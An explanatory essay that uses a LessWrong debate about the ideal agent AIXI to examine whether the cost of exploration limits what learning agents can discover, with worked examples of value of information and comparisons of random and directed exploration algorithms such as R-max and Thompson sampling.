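# Does the cost of exploration limit what a learning agent can discover?

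## The objection and the ideal agent it was aimed at

The cost of exploration is what a learner gives up to find out how the world responds to its actions. A doctor who tries an untested drug learns about the drug but puts the patient at risk. A firm that drills a test well pays for it whether or not it strikes oil. The same trade-off arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how machines can learn to act by trying things and receiving rewards.

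Theorists use ideal learners, which nobody could build, to define the best possible learning. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter described one, called AIXI, in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003). AIXI considers every environment a computer program could generate, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. One objection to such models is that they ignore the time, money and energy real learners need to gain knowledge. According to this objection, the models therefore misdescribe real learners, and anyone who reasons from them will exaggerate what a very intelligent machine could find out.

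### An argument on LessWrong

A developer of machine-learning software who posts as George3d6 (2019) made a blunt version of the complaint on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. In *Artificial general intelligence is here, and it's useless*, posted on 23 October 2019, the developer argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software with the full range of human intellectual ability, would matter far less than people on the forum expected. The post drew 22 comments, some of them cross, and a score of minus eight.

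The post opens with the half-joke that the planet already has about 7.7 billion general intelligences, most of them for hire at under two dollars an hour, and that nobody complains of a shortage. The part relevant to exploration is about how to test a supposed superhuman intelligence. George3d6 saw three ways: try it on past data, let it compete in a simulation, or give it real resources and watch what it does. Past data is enough to test a program that detects cancer, because doctors can establish later who had the disease, but not one that is supposed to cure cancer, because a patient who dies under one treatment cannot go back and take another. He thought simulation was too expensive to be much help. That leaves testing in the real world, which requires somebody to provide the money and materials and then wait.

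He made a similar point about tools. Bronze Age smiths were smart enough to make steel, but they had no furnace hot enough, no way to get the iron out of the ground, and no trade network to supply a steelworks. Max Planck, born into a Neolithic tribe, might have become a very clever shaman, but he would have had none of the instruments that twentieth-century physics depended on.

The post also claimed that a definition of intelligence probably does not exist. A commenter replied that AIXI provides one, as the most intelligent agent possible in the limit, defined without reference to human beings. The objection comes from George3d6's reply, which called AIXI a silly thought experiment. He wrote that he would grant the model to anyone willing to reduce the universe to a computable function that randomized exploration can pin down, provided that "exploration is free". In the real world, he argued,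 random exploration is expensive. He put the price of one "interesting" insight at a few hundred million dollars or, with a lower bar for "interesting", a lot of wasted time and electricity. He gave no source or calculation for the figure, so it is best read as a guess at the order of magnitude. Separately, he doubted that anybody could apply a preference for simple explanations to something as complicated as the world, and that the universe holds enough resources to simulate much of itself. He also allowed that he might be misunderstanding AIXI and asked to be corrected if so.

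The commenter who had proposed AIXI defended it as a useful idealisation, arguing that mathematics consists of thought experiments and science gets a great deal out of it. Programmers had also built rough approximations of AIXI that use random sampling, and these behaved with some intelligence. The commenter was not recommending AIXI as a way to build anything, and later compared it to the perfect rolling sphere of elementary physics, which is unrealistic but still the thing to understand first. The commenter directly answered the objections about simplicity and simulation, but did not answer the first objection on the list, which was about the cost of exploration.

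George3d6 then restated the objection in a different form. When people cannot model something, he wrote, they design an experiment and see what happens, and physicians cured infections with antibiotics before they had a coherent model of bacteria. He argued that an AGI with the same limits on its modelling would have to run experiments too. It might easily think of the right ones, but they might take too long, cost too much or be beyond current technology. In that case, even the AGI of science fiction would be only a slightly better scientist. The defender again replied about idealisation and approximation. Neither persuaded the other, though George3d6 conceded that his post had been rather bad at addressing AGI from the defender's angle.

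Nobody in the thread examined this objection. Doing so requires a more detailed description of AIXI than the thread gives.

### Agents, environments and the reasons to explore

Hutter begins with two systems that take turns. The *agent* is the learner that chooses actions. The *environment* is everything that answers those actions. Time runs in numbered cycles. In cycle $k$ the agent performs an action $a_k$, and the environment returns an observation $o_k$ together with a reward $r_k$, which is a number. Then cycle $k+1$ begins. (Hutter writes $y_k$ for the action and $x_k$ for the observation and reward taken together; the letters used here are easier to remember.)

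On a machine with two buttons, for example, pressing a button is the action, what appears on the display is the observation, and the coins that drop out are the reward. The same scheme applies to more complex settings. For a chemist, the environment includes the laboratory, the suppliers and the molecules.

The *history* is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every possible history. "Always press left" is a policy, and so is "press left until it gives no reward twice in a row, then always press right". Only the second responds to the history, and in this framework a learning agent is just one whose policy does so in a useful way.

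The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can within its *horizon*, which is how far ahead rewards count. The horizon may be a fixed lifetime of $m$ cycles, after which rewards no longer count, or come from discounting, where a reward counts for less the later it arrives. Hutter mostly uses a finite lifetime, because a sum of rewards over an endless future may have no definite value to maximise.

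An agent has reason to explore only if it does not know its environment. At every cycle, such an agent chooses between *exploitation*, which is taking the action that looks best on present knowledge, and *exploration*, which is acting to learn something even though it may get less reward now. Suppose an agent with two buttons has pressed the left one ten times, getting one coin each time, and has never pressed the right one. Pressing left again is exploitation. Pressing right is exploration, and it may reveal a better button or waste a turn.

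In *random exploration*, an agent picks its exploratory actions by chance, regardless of what it already knows. In *directed exploration*, it remembers what it has tried and chooses exploratory actions based on what it expects to learn from them.

The last piece is the *prior*, the probabilities an agent assigns to possible environments before it has any evidence. A gambler who starts out believing that most such machines favour the left button will need fewer presses to settle on it than one who thinks all arrangements equally likely. If the machine in fact favours the right button, the first gambler will probably take longer to find out.

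### AIXI in words and in symbols

Hutter reaches AIXI by starting with an easy problem and making it harder. In the easy version the agent knows the environment exactly. Call the environment $q$ and the policy $p$. Together they fix everything that will happen, so the total reward over a lifetime of $m$ cycles is a definite number:

$$V^{p,q} = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_m$$

The best policy is the one that makes this number largest. With two buttons and ten cycles, there are 1,024 possible sequences of presses, and one could check them all. Hutter acknowledges that this is unremarkable, because assuming a fully known environment removes the difficulty.

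Next he makes the environment uncertain. Let $\mu(q)$ be the probability that the environment is $q$. The best policy is now the one with the highest expected total, which means the total reward in each possible environment, weighted by the probability of that environment:

$$p^{\mu} = \arg\max_{p} \sum_{q} \mu(q)\, V^{p,q}$$

The symbol $\sum_q$ denotes the sum over all environments $q$, and $\arg\max_p$ denotes the policy $p$ that maximizes this sum. This is standard decision theory, but it requires somebody to supply $\mu$, which nobody can do for an agent in an unknown world.

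Hutter replaced the unknown $\mu$ with a universal prior, $\xi$, from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. Under this prior, every computer program is a hypothesis about the environment, and a program of $\ell$ bits has the weight $2^{-\ell}$. A program of 10 bits gets $1/1024$ and one of 13 bits gets $1/8192$, so the shorter one starts out eight times as credible. This preference for simple explanations is a numerical form of Occam's razor. No program gets zero weight, so the agent rules nothing out in advance. The only assumption about the world is that it follows some computable rule, which may involve chance as long as a program could compute the odds.

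With that prior in place, and with the choice spelled out cycle by cycle, AIXI selects its action in cycle $k$ as follows:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \bigl[\, r_k + \dots + r_m \,\bigr] W, \qquad\text{where}\qquad W = \sum_{q \in Q} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read from the right.

- $q$ is a program, $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, and $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is its weight.
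- The programs run on a universal computer, $U$, which is a machine that can run any program. $Q$ is the set of programs whose output is the string of observations and rewards $o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m$ when the agent performs the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. The part of that string up to cycle $k-1$ has already happened. A program that gets any of it wrong drops out, and this is how the agent learns from experience. The part from cycle $k$ on is a possible future, and $W$, the total weight of the programs in $Q$, is that future's weight.
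- $[\,r_k + \dots + r_m\,]$ is the reward the agent would collect in that future, from the present cycle $k$ to the last cycle $m$.
- The alternating $\sum$ and $\max$ signs work through the tree of futures. Each $\sum_{o\,r}$ adds up over everything the environment might return in a cycle, and each $\max_a$ picks the best action for that cycle.
- The $\arg\max$ at the front picks the action to perform now.

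Because the choice of $a_{k+1}$ stands to the right of the sum over $o_k r_k$, the agent makes that choice separately for each observation and reward it might have received by then. It therefore plans over policies, which can respond to what it observes, rather than over fixed lists of actions. The weights do not add up to one, as probabilities should, but dividing them all by the same number to correct this would not change the ranking of the actions.

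Suppose, for example, that only two programs still fit the history and one cycle remains. Under the 10-bit program, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives nothing. Under the 13-bit program, left gives nothing and right gives 5. The 10-bit program has eight times the weight of the 13-bit one, so AIXI assigns them probabilities of 8/9 and 1/9. The expected reward is 8/9 for left and 5/9 for right, so AIXI presses left. If right gave 10 under the 13-bit program, its expected reward would be 10/9, and AIXI would press it despite assigning a probability of 8/9 to getting nothing.

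Hutter, who invented AIXI, made large claims about how much the model is meant to explain. He wrote that there are strong arguments for AIXI being "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible", and he suggested it as a mathematical definition of AI. His reason was that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but would not produce a self-driving car, because nobody has written down exactly what problem the driver is solving. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) described AIXI as a model for "a super intelligent agent". The defender on LessWrong was repeating Hutter's claim more or less faithfully.

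Hutter was just as open that AIXI ignores limits on computation. It is uncomputable because no program can carry out its sum over all programs exactly, however long it runs. He also constructed a cut-down version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs up to a length $l$ and a running time $t$. Its computing time is of the order $t \cdot 2^l$, which for programs of 100 bits is already about $10^{30}$ times $t$. Exploration differs from computation because it uses up actions, while computation happens between them. A model could therefore ignore the computation an agent needs and still count the actions it uses to explore, or the reverse.

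### The objection as an argument

George3d6 never laid his reasoning out in steps. Put in order, it has four premises.

1. Learning about the world requires exploring it.
2. The exploring is random.
3. Each insight gained in this way is expensive.
4. In the ideal model, exploration is free.

From these he drew two conclusions.

- **A.** The model is no usable account of intelligence.
- **B.** Its experiments would hold back even a superhuman learner.

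The first premise comes from his remarks about experiments and from the cancer example, where no one can learn from past records what an untried treatment would have done. To support conclusion B, the premise has to make a stronger claim than it may seem to make, namely that thinking harder about existing evidence is no substitute for new trials, at least for the questions people most want answered.

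Premise 2 is ambiguous. George3d6 was describing how he thought AIXI learns when he wrote of a universe that "randomized exploration" could pin down, but he was describing the real world when he added that random exploration is expensive. The claim about AIXI's formula and the claim about how scientists, animals and machines discover things need separate tests. Premise 2 also partly supports premise 3, because an agent that tries things blindly will generally fail more times per discovery than one that chooses its trials carefully.

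Premise 3 is an empirical claim about prices. The few hundred million dollars may be about right for some discoveries and absurd for others, and a single figure combines two quantities that can vary separately: how many trials a discovery takes and what each trial costs. Premise 4 is a claim about mathematics, so we can check it against the formula. The units complicate this, because George3d6 counted the cost in dollars, hours and electricity, while AIXI counts only reward.

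The two conclusions are independent, though George3d6 moved between them as if they were one. A is about a definition and rests mainly on premise 4, together with an unstated assumption that a usable account of intelligence must count the resources a learner uses to learn. B is about what would happen if someone built a machine much more capable than any human scientist. It rests on premises 1 and 3 and on an unstated assumption that greater intelligence would not greatly reduce the number of experiments needed or the cost of each. B does not depend on AIXI or on any of Hutter's other work.

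Either conclusion could hold without the other. AIXI might be a poor definition because it ignores costs that any sensible account should include, even if a real superhuman learner would need so few experiments that the costs hardly slowed it down. Or AIXI might be a good definition of the best possible behaviour in an unknown world, and that behaviour might still be slow because some facts can be learned only by running a trial and waiting for the result. The defender on LessWrong addressed only A, so even a completely successful defence would not have affected B.

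## Which costs of exploring the ideal agent pays

George3d6's fourth premise was that AIXI explores at no cost. Whether that is true depends on which cost he meant, because exploration can have three kinds. For example, a chemist might try a new catalyst. If it fails, she loses the batch that the old catalyst would have produced, which is *reward given up*. The trial also takes one of the limited number of weeks before her contract ends, so it uses *steps of a limited lifetime*. It also uses *resources*, namely electricity and materials to run the trial and computing time to plan it.

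When AIXI explores, it gives up reward and uses up steps. The resources it uses to act count against it only if someone includes them in the reward, and the resources it uses to think never count. So the premise is mostly wrong, although this last omission is real and close to the one George3d6 complained about.

### Paying in reward

Under Hutter's formula, the agent chooses an exploratory action, like any other, only if it has the highest expected total reward. The formula includes no bonus for novelty and no schedule for trying things out. An action with a low immediate reward can sometimes have the highest expected total, because it may reveal which of two later courses is better, and the total includes the benefit of then taking the better one.

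Suppose an agent has $T$ rounds left and two options. The safe option gives a reward of 0.5 every round. The agent has never tried the other option, which gives 1 every round with probability $p$ and otherwise gives 0 every round. Since the reward never varies, one trial shows the agent which reward the untried option gives.

An agent that sticks to the safe option collects $0.5T$. If it tries the other option in the first round, one of two things happens:

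- With probability $p$ the option is good. The agent gets 1, stays with it, and ends with $T$.
- With probability $1-p$ the option is bad. The agent gets 0, goes back to the safe option for the other $T-1$ rounds, and ends with $0.5(T-1)$.

The average gain from trying is therefore

$$pT + (1-p)\cdot 0.5(T-1) - 0.5T = 0.5\,\bigl(p(T+1) - 1\bigr).$$

With $T = 9$, this is positive whenever $p$ is above 0.1. For example, at $p = 0.2$, trying the unknown option yields 5 on average, compared with 4.5 for playing safe.

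In the first round, the agent gives up 0.3 by making that trial, because it swaps a certain 0.5 for an expected 0.2. In return, it gets a 20% chance of earning an extra 0.5 in each of the eight later rounds, which is worth 0.8. That 0.8 is the *value of information*, the expected gain in later reward from what an action reveals. AIXI explores if and only if the value of information exceeds the reward given up.

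AIXI gets its $p$ by giving simpler programs more weight. Suppose only two programs fit the history, a 10-bit one in which the untried option is bad and a 13-bit one in which it is good. Then $p$ is 1/9, just above the threshold for nine rounds, so AIXI would try the option. With eight rounds left, the expected gain from trying it is zero, and with seven, AIXI would leave it alone, even though its beliefs would be the same.

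The blog post *Emergent Exploration* has a similar example with two places, A and B. The reward in A is always 0. The reward in B is either always 1 or always −1, and the agent thinks these are equally likely. If it goes to B, it can stay there if the reward is 1 and return to A if the reward is −1, for an average total reward of $0.5(L-1)$ over $L$ steps. The average reward of the first visit is zero, so the agent expects to lose nothing by exploring and will go to B if its lifetime is longer than one step.

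Looking only one step ahead stops an agent from exploring. Hutter demonstrates this with an agent that must find the smallest value of an unknown function. The function has two inputs, and its value at each is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. The agent tries one input and gets 2. It expects 2.5 from the other, so if it cares only about the next value, it will repeat the first input forever and never find out whether the other gives 1. An agent that minimises the sum of all the values will switch if at least four rounds remain, because switching raises the sum by 0.5 on average now but lowers it by 0.25 on average in every later round. Hutter also proved that an agent of this second kind, using the universal prior, will test every input on a finite list if its horizon is long enough.

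### Paying in steps

Exploration also costs steps, and an agent can run out of them even when failures don't reduce its reward. Another of Hutter's examples is the search for a molecule that tastes as much like strawberry as possible. He points out that the goal must be stated carefully. If the score is the average over all the molecules the agent proposes, every bad one lowers it. If only the last molecule counts, the agent can propose bad ones along the way without losing reward. But with 20 trials and 100 candidates, it will still leave 80 untested, so it has to choose well which ones to try.

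The shortage is far worse for the universal agent. Hutter considers a lifetime of about $2^{32}$ cycles, or some four billion, and $2^{65536}$ possible combinations of an action and a perception. No amount of thinking would let an agent work through them all, and Hutter says the lifetime is much too short to try every possible output.

Slow experiments also use up steps. In the example with the safe option, suppose testing the unknown one takes three of the nine rounds and yields no reward during that time. The agent gives up 1.5 in reward from the safe option, then gains an extra 0.5 in each of the remaining six rounds with probability $p$, or $3p$ on average. The threshold for $p$ rises to 0.5, from 0.1 with an instant result. George3d6 worried that an AGI's experiments might take too long. AIXI accounts for such delays if the programs it finds credible predict them.

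### Putting money and energy into the reward

Hutter's formula has no separate term for money or energy, but the reward can measure anything. If the first use of the unknown option carries a one-off fee of 2, subtracted from the reward, the average gain becomes $0.5(p(T+1)-1) - 2$, which is positive when $p$ is above $5/(T+1)$.

| Rounds left | Worth trying without a fee if $p$ is above | Worth trying with a fee of 2 if $p$ is above |
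|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | never |
| 4 | 0.2 | never |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

With nine rounds left, the fee raises the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5. If one unit of reward is worth 100 million dollars, the fee is 200 million, roughly the price George3d6 put on an interesting insight. At that price AIXI would pay for a trial only when the odds and the time left to use the result justified the fee, so it wouldn't experiment at random or very often.

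There is a small technical snag. Hutter assumes that rewards are never negative, and the fee pushes the reward for the trial round down to −1 or −2. Adding 2 to the reward in every round solves the problem. Both plans last nine rounds, so both totals rise by 18 and their order stays the same. (This wouldn't work if one of the plans could shorten the agent's life, because the longer-lived plan would collect the bonus more often.)

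A tight budget can also affect AIXI when its reward doesn't subtract what it spends. If the agent spends its grant on one experiment and the supplier then refuses to deliver materials for the next, the refusal is part of the environment, so AIXI takes it into account like any other consequence of its actions. Energy can work the same way. Hutter describes a robot that runs perfectly until its battery is nearly empty, then stops and gets zero reward from then on. No reward is deducted for the electricity it uses, but when it runs out, the robot loses everything it could have earned later.

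This defence of AIXI has two limits. First, somebody has to choose the exchange rate between dollars and reward, and a bad choice will produce an agent that experiments too much or too little. Second, AIXI starts out knowing nothing about prices or anything else, so it relies on the fee its credible programs predict, which early on may be far from the real one. Exploration still has a cost for AIXI in both cases, but AIXI may misjudge how much.

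### The free part is thinking

The cost of thinking can't be fixed in a similar way. *AIXIjs*, Aslanides's website about AIXI and its relatives, describes these models as attempts to say what would be rational "if computation weren't an issue". AIXI does all its planning between actions, while the environment stands still. The planning uses no cycles or electricity, so there is nothing to subtract from the reward.

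Hutter deliberately separated data efficiency, meaning how few cycles an agent needs to learn something, from the efficient use of computing time. He calls this separation one of the key insights behind the theory. In his example, AIXI receives a message encrypted with RSA, a standard method whose security rests on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. If AIXI also has the public key, it already has nearly all the information it needs, and the rule for decoding is short, so it can learn to read such messages in very few cycles. A real computer with the same information could take impractically long to decode them.

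AIXI's unlimited computation matters for exploration because experiments and calculation can often replace each other. An engineer who can't calculate the flow of air over a wing tests a model of it in a wind tunnel. AIXI never has to run an experiment to find out something that already follows from what it has seen, so it can get by with fewer experiments than a real learner with the same evidence. George3d6 was right that AIXI avoids the cost of experiments that people run only because they can't model something. But it still bears the cost of any experiment whose result it can't work out from what it has seen.

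AIXI's computation also takes place outside the environment it acts in. Its planning assumes that it will keep choosing actions by the same formula, whatever breaks in the environment. It therefore has no reason to protect the machine that runs it, except to keep receiving rewards.

*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AIXI with an *embedded* agent, one that is part of its environment. Its example of such an environment is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell changes according to its eight neighbours. These simple rules can carry out any computation, so a patch of the grid could in principle be an agent. This agent could think only with its own cells, and the rest of the grid would keep changing while it thought. However large it grew, it would always have less capacity than the world around it. The paper also mentions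 work that imposes explicit limits on an agent's computing or energy use.

Researchers still use the ideal agent as a reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Hutter, places Universal AI, the theory built around AIXI, at the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. AIXI has all the computation it could use, but the report's discussion of how quickly real systems might move along that continuum begins with computing power. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues estimate that better hardware, more investment and more efficient algorithms together multiply the effective supply of computing power by about ten each year.

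### Two attempts to limit the thinking

Hutter's cut-down version, AIXI*tl*, replaces the sum over all programs with a choice among a finite number of them. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will collect. To prevent a program from being chosen because of an inflated estimate, Hutter admits only programs with a mathematical proof that they never overestimate their reward.

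1. Before the first cycle, write out every possible proof up to a chosen length, and keep the programs that some valid proof certifies as honest.
2. Discard any program longer than $l$ bits.
3. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs for at most $t$ steps each. A program that hasn't finished by then gets a claim of zero.
4. Take the action proposed by the program with the highest claim.

Each cycle takes computing time of order $t \cdot 2^l$, because about $2^l$ programs run for $t$ steps each. The search for proofs takes far longer, but AIXI*tl* does it only once. In return, AIXI*tl* can claim at least as much reward as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof of honesty. It excludes programs without such a proof, even if they act well.

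AIXI*tl* treats exploration as AIXI does. It can select a program that proposes an experiment if the program can prove that the expected total reward is high enough. AIXI*tl*'s computation is finite, but the limit $t$ applies only to each program it compares. AIXI*tl* itself runs for about $2^l$ times as long, and the environment still waits until it has finished. Nothing is subtracted from the reward for the time or electricity used.

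In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) built a version of AIXI that runs on an ordinary computer. They replaced the class of all programs with a much smaller class of predictors that look only a limited distance back into the history. The tree of possible futures remained a problem, because its size grows exponentially with the horizon. With two actions and four possible responses at each step, the tree has about a billion branches at ten steps and about a billion billion at twenty.

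Their program therefore samples the tree. It plays out one imagined future after another, using its current model of the environment to supply the responses, and averages the rewards. It has to decide which branches to sample, and for this Veness and colleagues used an explicit exploration rule. At each point in the tree, the program picks the action with the highest sum of two terms: the average reward the action has earned so far, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a bonus

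$$C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}.$$

Here $T(h)$ is the number of times the search has reached this point, $T(ha)$ is the number of times it has then chosen action $a$, and the constant $C$ sets the weight of the bonus. An action the search has rarely chosen gets a larger bonus, so the search eventually comes back to it. Once the search leaves the part of the tree it has already built, it picks actions at random until it reaches the horizon.

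All of this happens in simulation, so a poor choice inside the tree wastes a little computing time but no real action. For the real actions, Veness and colleagues say their method would, in principle, select actions that gather information whenever doing so raised expected future reward. This holds if their class of predictors contains the true environment and there is enough computing power.

Limited computation is an obstacle, however, because an agent that can plan only a few rounds ahead will miss benefits that arrive later. In the earlier example, the unknown option with $p = 0.2$ and no fee is worth trying only if more than four rounds remain. An agent that plans three rounds ahead will therefore never try it, even with a thousand rounds to go. The usual fix is a heuristic that makes the agent try something different every so often, regardless of its plan. *Emergent Exploration* also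 acknowledges that practical learners that don't plan with a model may never find the best policy unless somebody designs their exploration by hand.

So exploration rules of this kind are a substitute for a calculation that nobody can carry out. A reader who met AIXI through its approximations could easily take the substitute for part of the theory. (Aslanides describes another added rule, which makes up for the fact that even the ideal agent can explore too little.)

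### Assumptions that do make exploring cheap

Learning theory does contain models in which exploration costs little or nothing, and George3d6's complaint fits them better than it fits AIXI.

Some of them allow *free resets*, meaning that after a failed attempt the learner goes back to the start and tries again. The nearest thing in Hutter's paper is an environment that divides into independent episodes, such as a series of chess games. Losing one game doesn't affect the next, so a reckless move can ruin only the rest of that game. George3d6's cancer patient, by contrast, can't go back and take the other treatment. Hutter treats independent episodes as a special case that is too narrow for AI in general. His full model defines a situation by the entire history, so AIXI never meets the same one twice and can't count on being able to undo its mistakes.

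Other models give the learner *a simulator that it can query at will*, a program that takes any situation and action and returns a possible next situation and reward. Anybody can write one for Go from the rules, and a learner can then play millions of games for the price of the electricity. The tree-search method that Veness and colleagues adapted originally needed a simulator, but they couldn't assume one for an unknown world. Their agent therefore has to learn its model from real experience, and the futures it imagines are only as accurate as that model. AIXI is in a similar position because its collection of programs includes every possible simulator, but it doesn't know which one is right and can sometimes find out only by acting.

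The assumption of *unlimited time* can also keep exploration from lowering an agent's score. Suppose the score is the average reward per cycle over an endless future. Hutter points out that in simple environments, an agent could follow any policy for the first $k$ cycles, even if $k$ is a million, and the best one afterwards, and its average would be the same as if it had acted perfectly from the start. Some guarantees about long-run learning have a similar weakness. They may promise only that the fraction of wrong decisions shrinks towards zero, and they may count a ruinous decision as a single error. Hutter thinks such theorems are often too weak to be useful in practice.

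A designer can also change the agent's goal. Aslanides describes *knowledge-seeking agents*, which plan as AIXI does but value information gained instead of reward. Such an agent gives up no reward by exploring, but it still has to decide which experiment to do next.

AIXI with a finite lifetime relies on none of these assumptions, and Hutter gives an example that shows why we should be wary of removing the time limit. In the example, $s$ days of unpaid work earn up to $s^2$ days of holiday, and only the holidays count as reward. An agent with 110 days does best to work for 10 and rest for 100. An agent with more time should work longer before resting. Without a time limit, another day of work would always earn a longer holiday, so the agent never stops working and its total reward is zero.

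## Random exploration compared with directed exploration

AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected total reward, so George3d6's second premise, that exploration is random, is wrong about AIXI. Real learners do often explore at random, though, and this can waste an enormous number of trials, mostly because they forget what they have tried. An agent that remembers doesn't have to repeat its failures, and on some problems this cuts a search from millions of steps to a few hundred.

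### Twenty rooms with two doors each

Suppose an agent is exploring 20 rooms in a row. Each room has two doors that look alike, one leading on and the other leading back to the first room. The door leading on from room 20 opens onto a prize. The rooms are numbered, so the agent always knows which room it is in. Going through a door takes one step.

An agent that tosses a fair coin in every room gets the prize only after choosing correctly 20 times in a row. Let $E_n$ be the average number of steps it needs to get through $n$ rooms. It must first get through $n-1$ rooms, then spend one more step on a door. Half the time that door leads back to the start, and the agent faces the whole task again:

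$$E_n = E_{n-1} + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}E_n, \qquad\text{so}\qquad E_n = 2E_{n-1} + 2.$$

Since $E_0 = 0$, the averages are 2, 6, 14, 30 and so on, and the average for $n$ rooms is $2^{n+1} - 2$. For 20 rooms this gives $2^{21} - 2$, or 2,097,150 steps.

Now suppose the agent remembers where each door led but, in the worst case, picks the wrong door first in every room. In room $k$, the mistake takes one step, and returning to room $k$ takes $k-1$ more, because the agent already knows the way through the earlier rooms. The mistakes add up to $1 + 2 + \dots + 20 = 210$ steps. Going through the 20 right doors for the first time adds 20, for a total of 230. On average, the agent makes half as many mistakes and needs 125 steps.

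| Rooms | Coin tossing, average steps | Remembering, most steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62 | 20 |
| 10 | 2,046 | 65 |
| 20 | 2,097,150 | 230 |
| 40 | about 2.2 trillion | 860 |

At one step per second, the coin tosser needs about 24 days to get through 20 rooms, and the agent with a memory needs less than four minutes. The second agent uses a simple method. It keeps one note per room, much as a chemist records which reactions failed.

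*A Complexity Analysis of Cooperative Mechanisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Whitehead, 1991) gave an early proof that random search can take exponential time. Whitehead studied Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the future reward from each action in each situation and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. If every estimate starts at zero and only the goal gives a reward, all actions look equally good, so the agent wanders at random until it first reaches the goal.

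Whitehead proved that if random actions lead away from the goal more often than they lead closer, the expected search time grows exponentially with the greatest possible distance from the goal. If 55% of actions lead away and 45% lead closer, every ten steps added to that distance multiply the expected time by about seven. He expected many interesting problems to be like this. For example, a robot that builds an engine by fitting parts together at random will make far more useless or harmful moves than helpful ones. His proof covers only idealised problems, in which the agent can undo any action and the mix of good and bad moves is nearly the same everywhere.

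Thrun's *Efficient Exploration In Reinforcement Learning* (1992) compares this exponential cost with what directed methods can do. *Efficient Exploration*, a set of lecture notes from the Technion in Israel, credits Thrun with the distinction between directed and undirected exploration and lists random choice among the undirected methods. One directed method is to count the visits to each situation and head for the least visited.

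A small change can turn an undirected learner into a directed one. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, showed that when actions have predictable results, a simple change to the task's representation or to the starting estimates keeps the number of steps needed to reach a goal from growing exponentially. Suppose the agent loses one point per step and all estimates start at zero. Any action it tries then gets a negative estimate, so the agent prefers actions it hasn't tried, even though it has no separate rule for exploring.

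### How directed methods choose what to try

*R-max*, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2001, applies this optimism systematically. It works with *states*, the different situations an agent can be in, such as the rooms of the chain.

1. Assume that any action the agent hasn't tried often enough leads to the highest possible reward, for ever.
2. Work out the best policy under that assumption, and follow it.
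3. Once the agent has tried an action often enough, replace the assumption with what actually happened, and plan again.

The agent either gets a high reward or learns that the action was worse than it assumed. In the chain, one try is enough to learn what a door does, so R-max tests each wrong door at most once and needs at most 230 steps.

The algorithm of Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, makes an explicit decision about whether to explore.

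1. In a state that it doesn't yet know well, the agent takes the action it has tried least often there and records the result.
2. When it has tried every action in a state often enough to estimate the results accurately, it adds that state to a map of known states. One extra point on the map stands for everything unknown.
3. From a known state, the agent makes two plans on this map. One collects as much reward as possible within the known states, and the other has the best chance of reaching the unknown within a set number of steps.
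4. If the reward from the exploitation plan is close to the best available anywhere, the agent follows it. Otherwise it follows the exploration plan.

To compare the rewards in step 4, the agent would have to know the best reward available in a world it hasn't finished exploring. Kearns and Singh first assume the agent is given this value, then remove the assumption by having the agent follow the exploration plan whenever that plan has a good enough chance of reaching an unknown state.

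They proved that at least one of the two plans is always worth following. If the best policy for the whole environment mostly stays within the known states, the agent can use its map to find one about as good. Otherwise, the best policy has a fair chance of leaving the known states, and the agent can find a way out. For example, if the highest possible return is 1 and no plan within the known states comes within 0.1 of the best return, then some plan has more than a 10% chance of reaching an unknown state. The agent collects more data each time it reaches one, and because the number of states is finite, it must eventually stop exploring.

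Both algorithms plan several steps ahead in order to explore, which an agent can't do by taking occasional random actions. An agent that knows the right doors in rooms 1 to 12 can plan a walk to room 13 to test a door there. An agent that chooses doors by coin toss will pick those 12 doors in a row only once in 4,096 attempts on average.

*Thompson sampling* explores at random, but uses evidence to set the probabilities. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes a version for very general environments. The agent draws one possible world at random, with more chance of drawing worlds in proportion to how probable it currently believes they are. It acts for a while as if that world were real, updates its beliefs, and draws again.

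The chain has $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible arrangements of right doors. A Thompson sampler draws one arrangement and follows it until a door sends it back to the start. It can then rule out the half of the remaining arrangements in which that door was right. If the agent draws a new arrangement immediately, it needs at most 230 steps to reach the prize. If it instead follows each arrangement for a full 20 steps, it needs at most 420, because every 20-step period either reaches the prize or exposes another wrong door. Choosing at random therefore does little harm here as long as the agent learns from the result.

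An agent can also seek *information gain*, the expected reduction in its uncertainty about which world it is in. A million equally likely arrangements amount to 20 bits of uncertainty, one per room. The agent gains one bit from the first door it tries in each room, whatever happens, and nothing from going through a familiar door. It therefore keeps heading for rooms it hasn't tested.

In a noisy world, such an agent needs to distinguish uncertainty about which hypothesis is true from randomness in the environment, as Aslanides and colleagues do. A screen showing fair coin tosses is endlessly unpredictable, but an agent that already knows the coin is fair learns nothing from it. An agent that sought unlikely observations could watch the screen forever.

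### What the guarantees require

Kearns and Singh proved that, with high probability, their agent comes close to the best achievable performance after a *polynomial* number of actions. This number grows like a fixed power of the number of states and the other quantities that define the problem, rather than exponentially. The computing time is also polynomial. *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, a reading list on the machine-learning blog Hunch.net, credits R-max with the same result.

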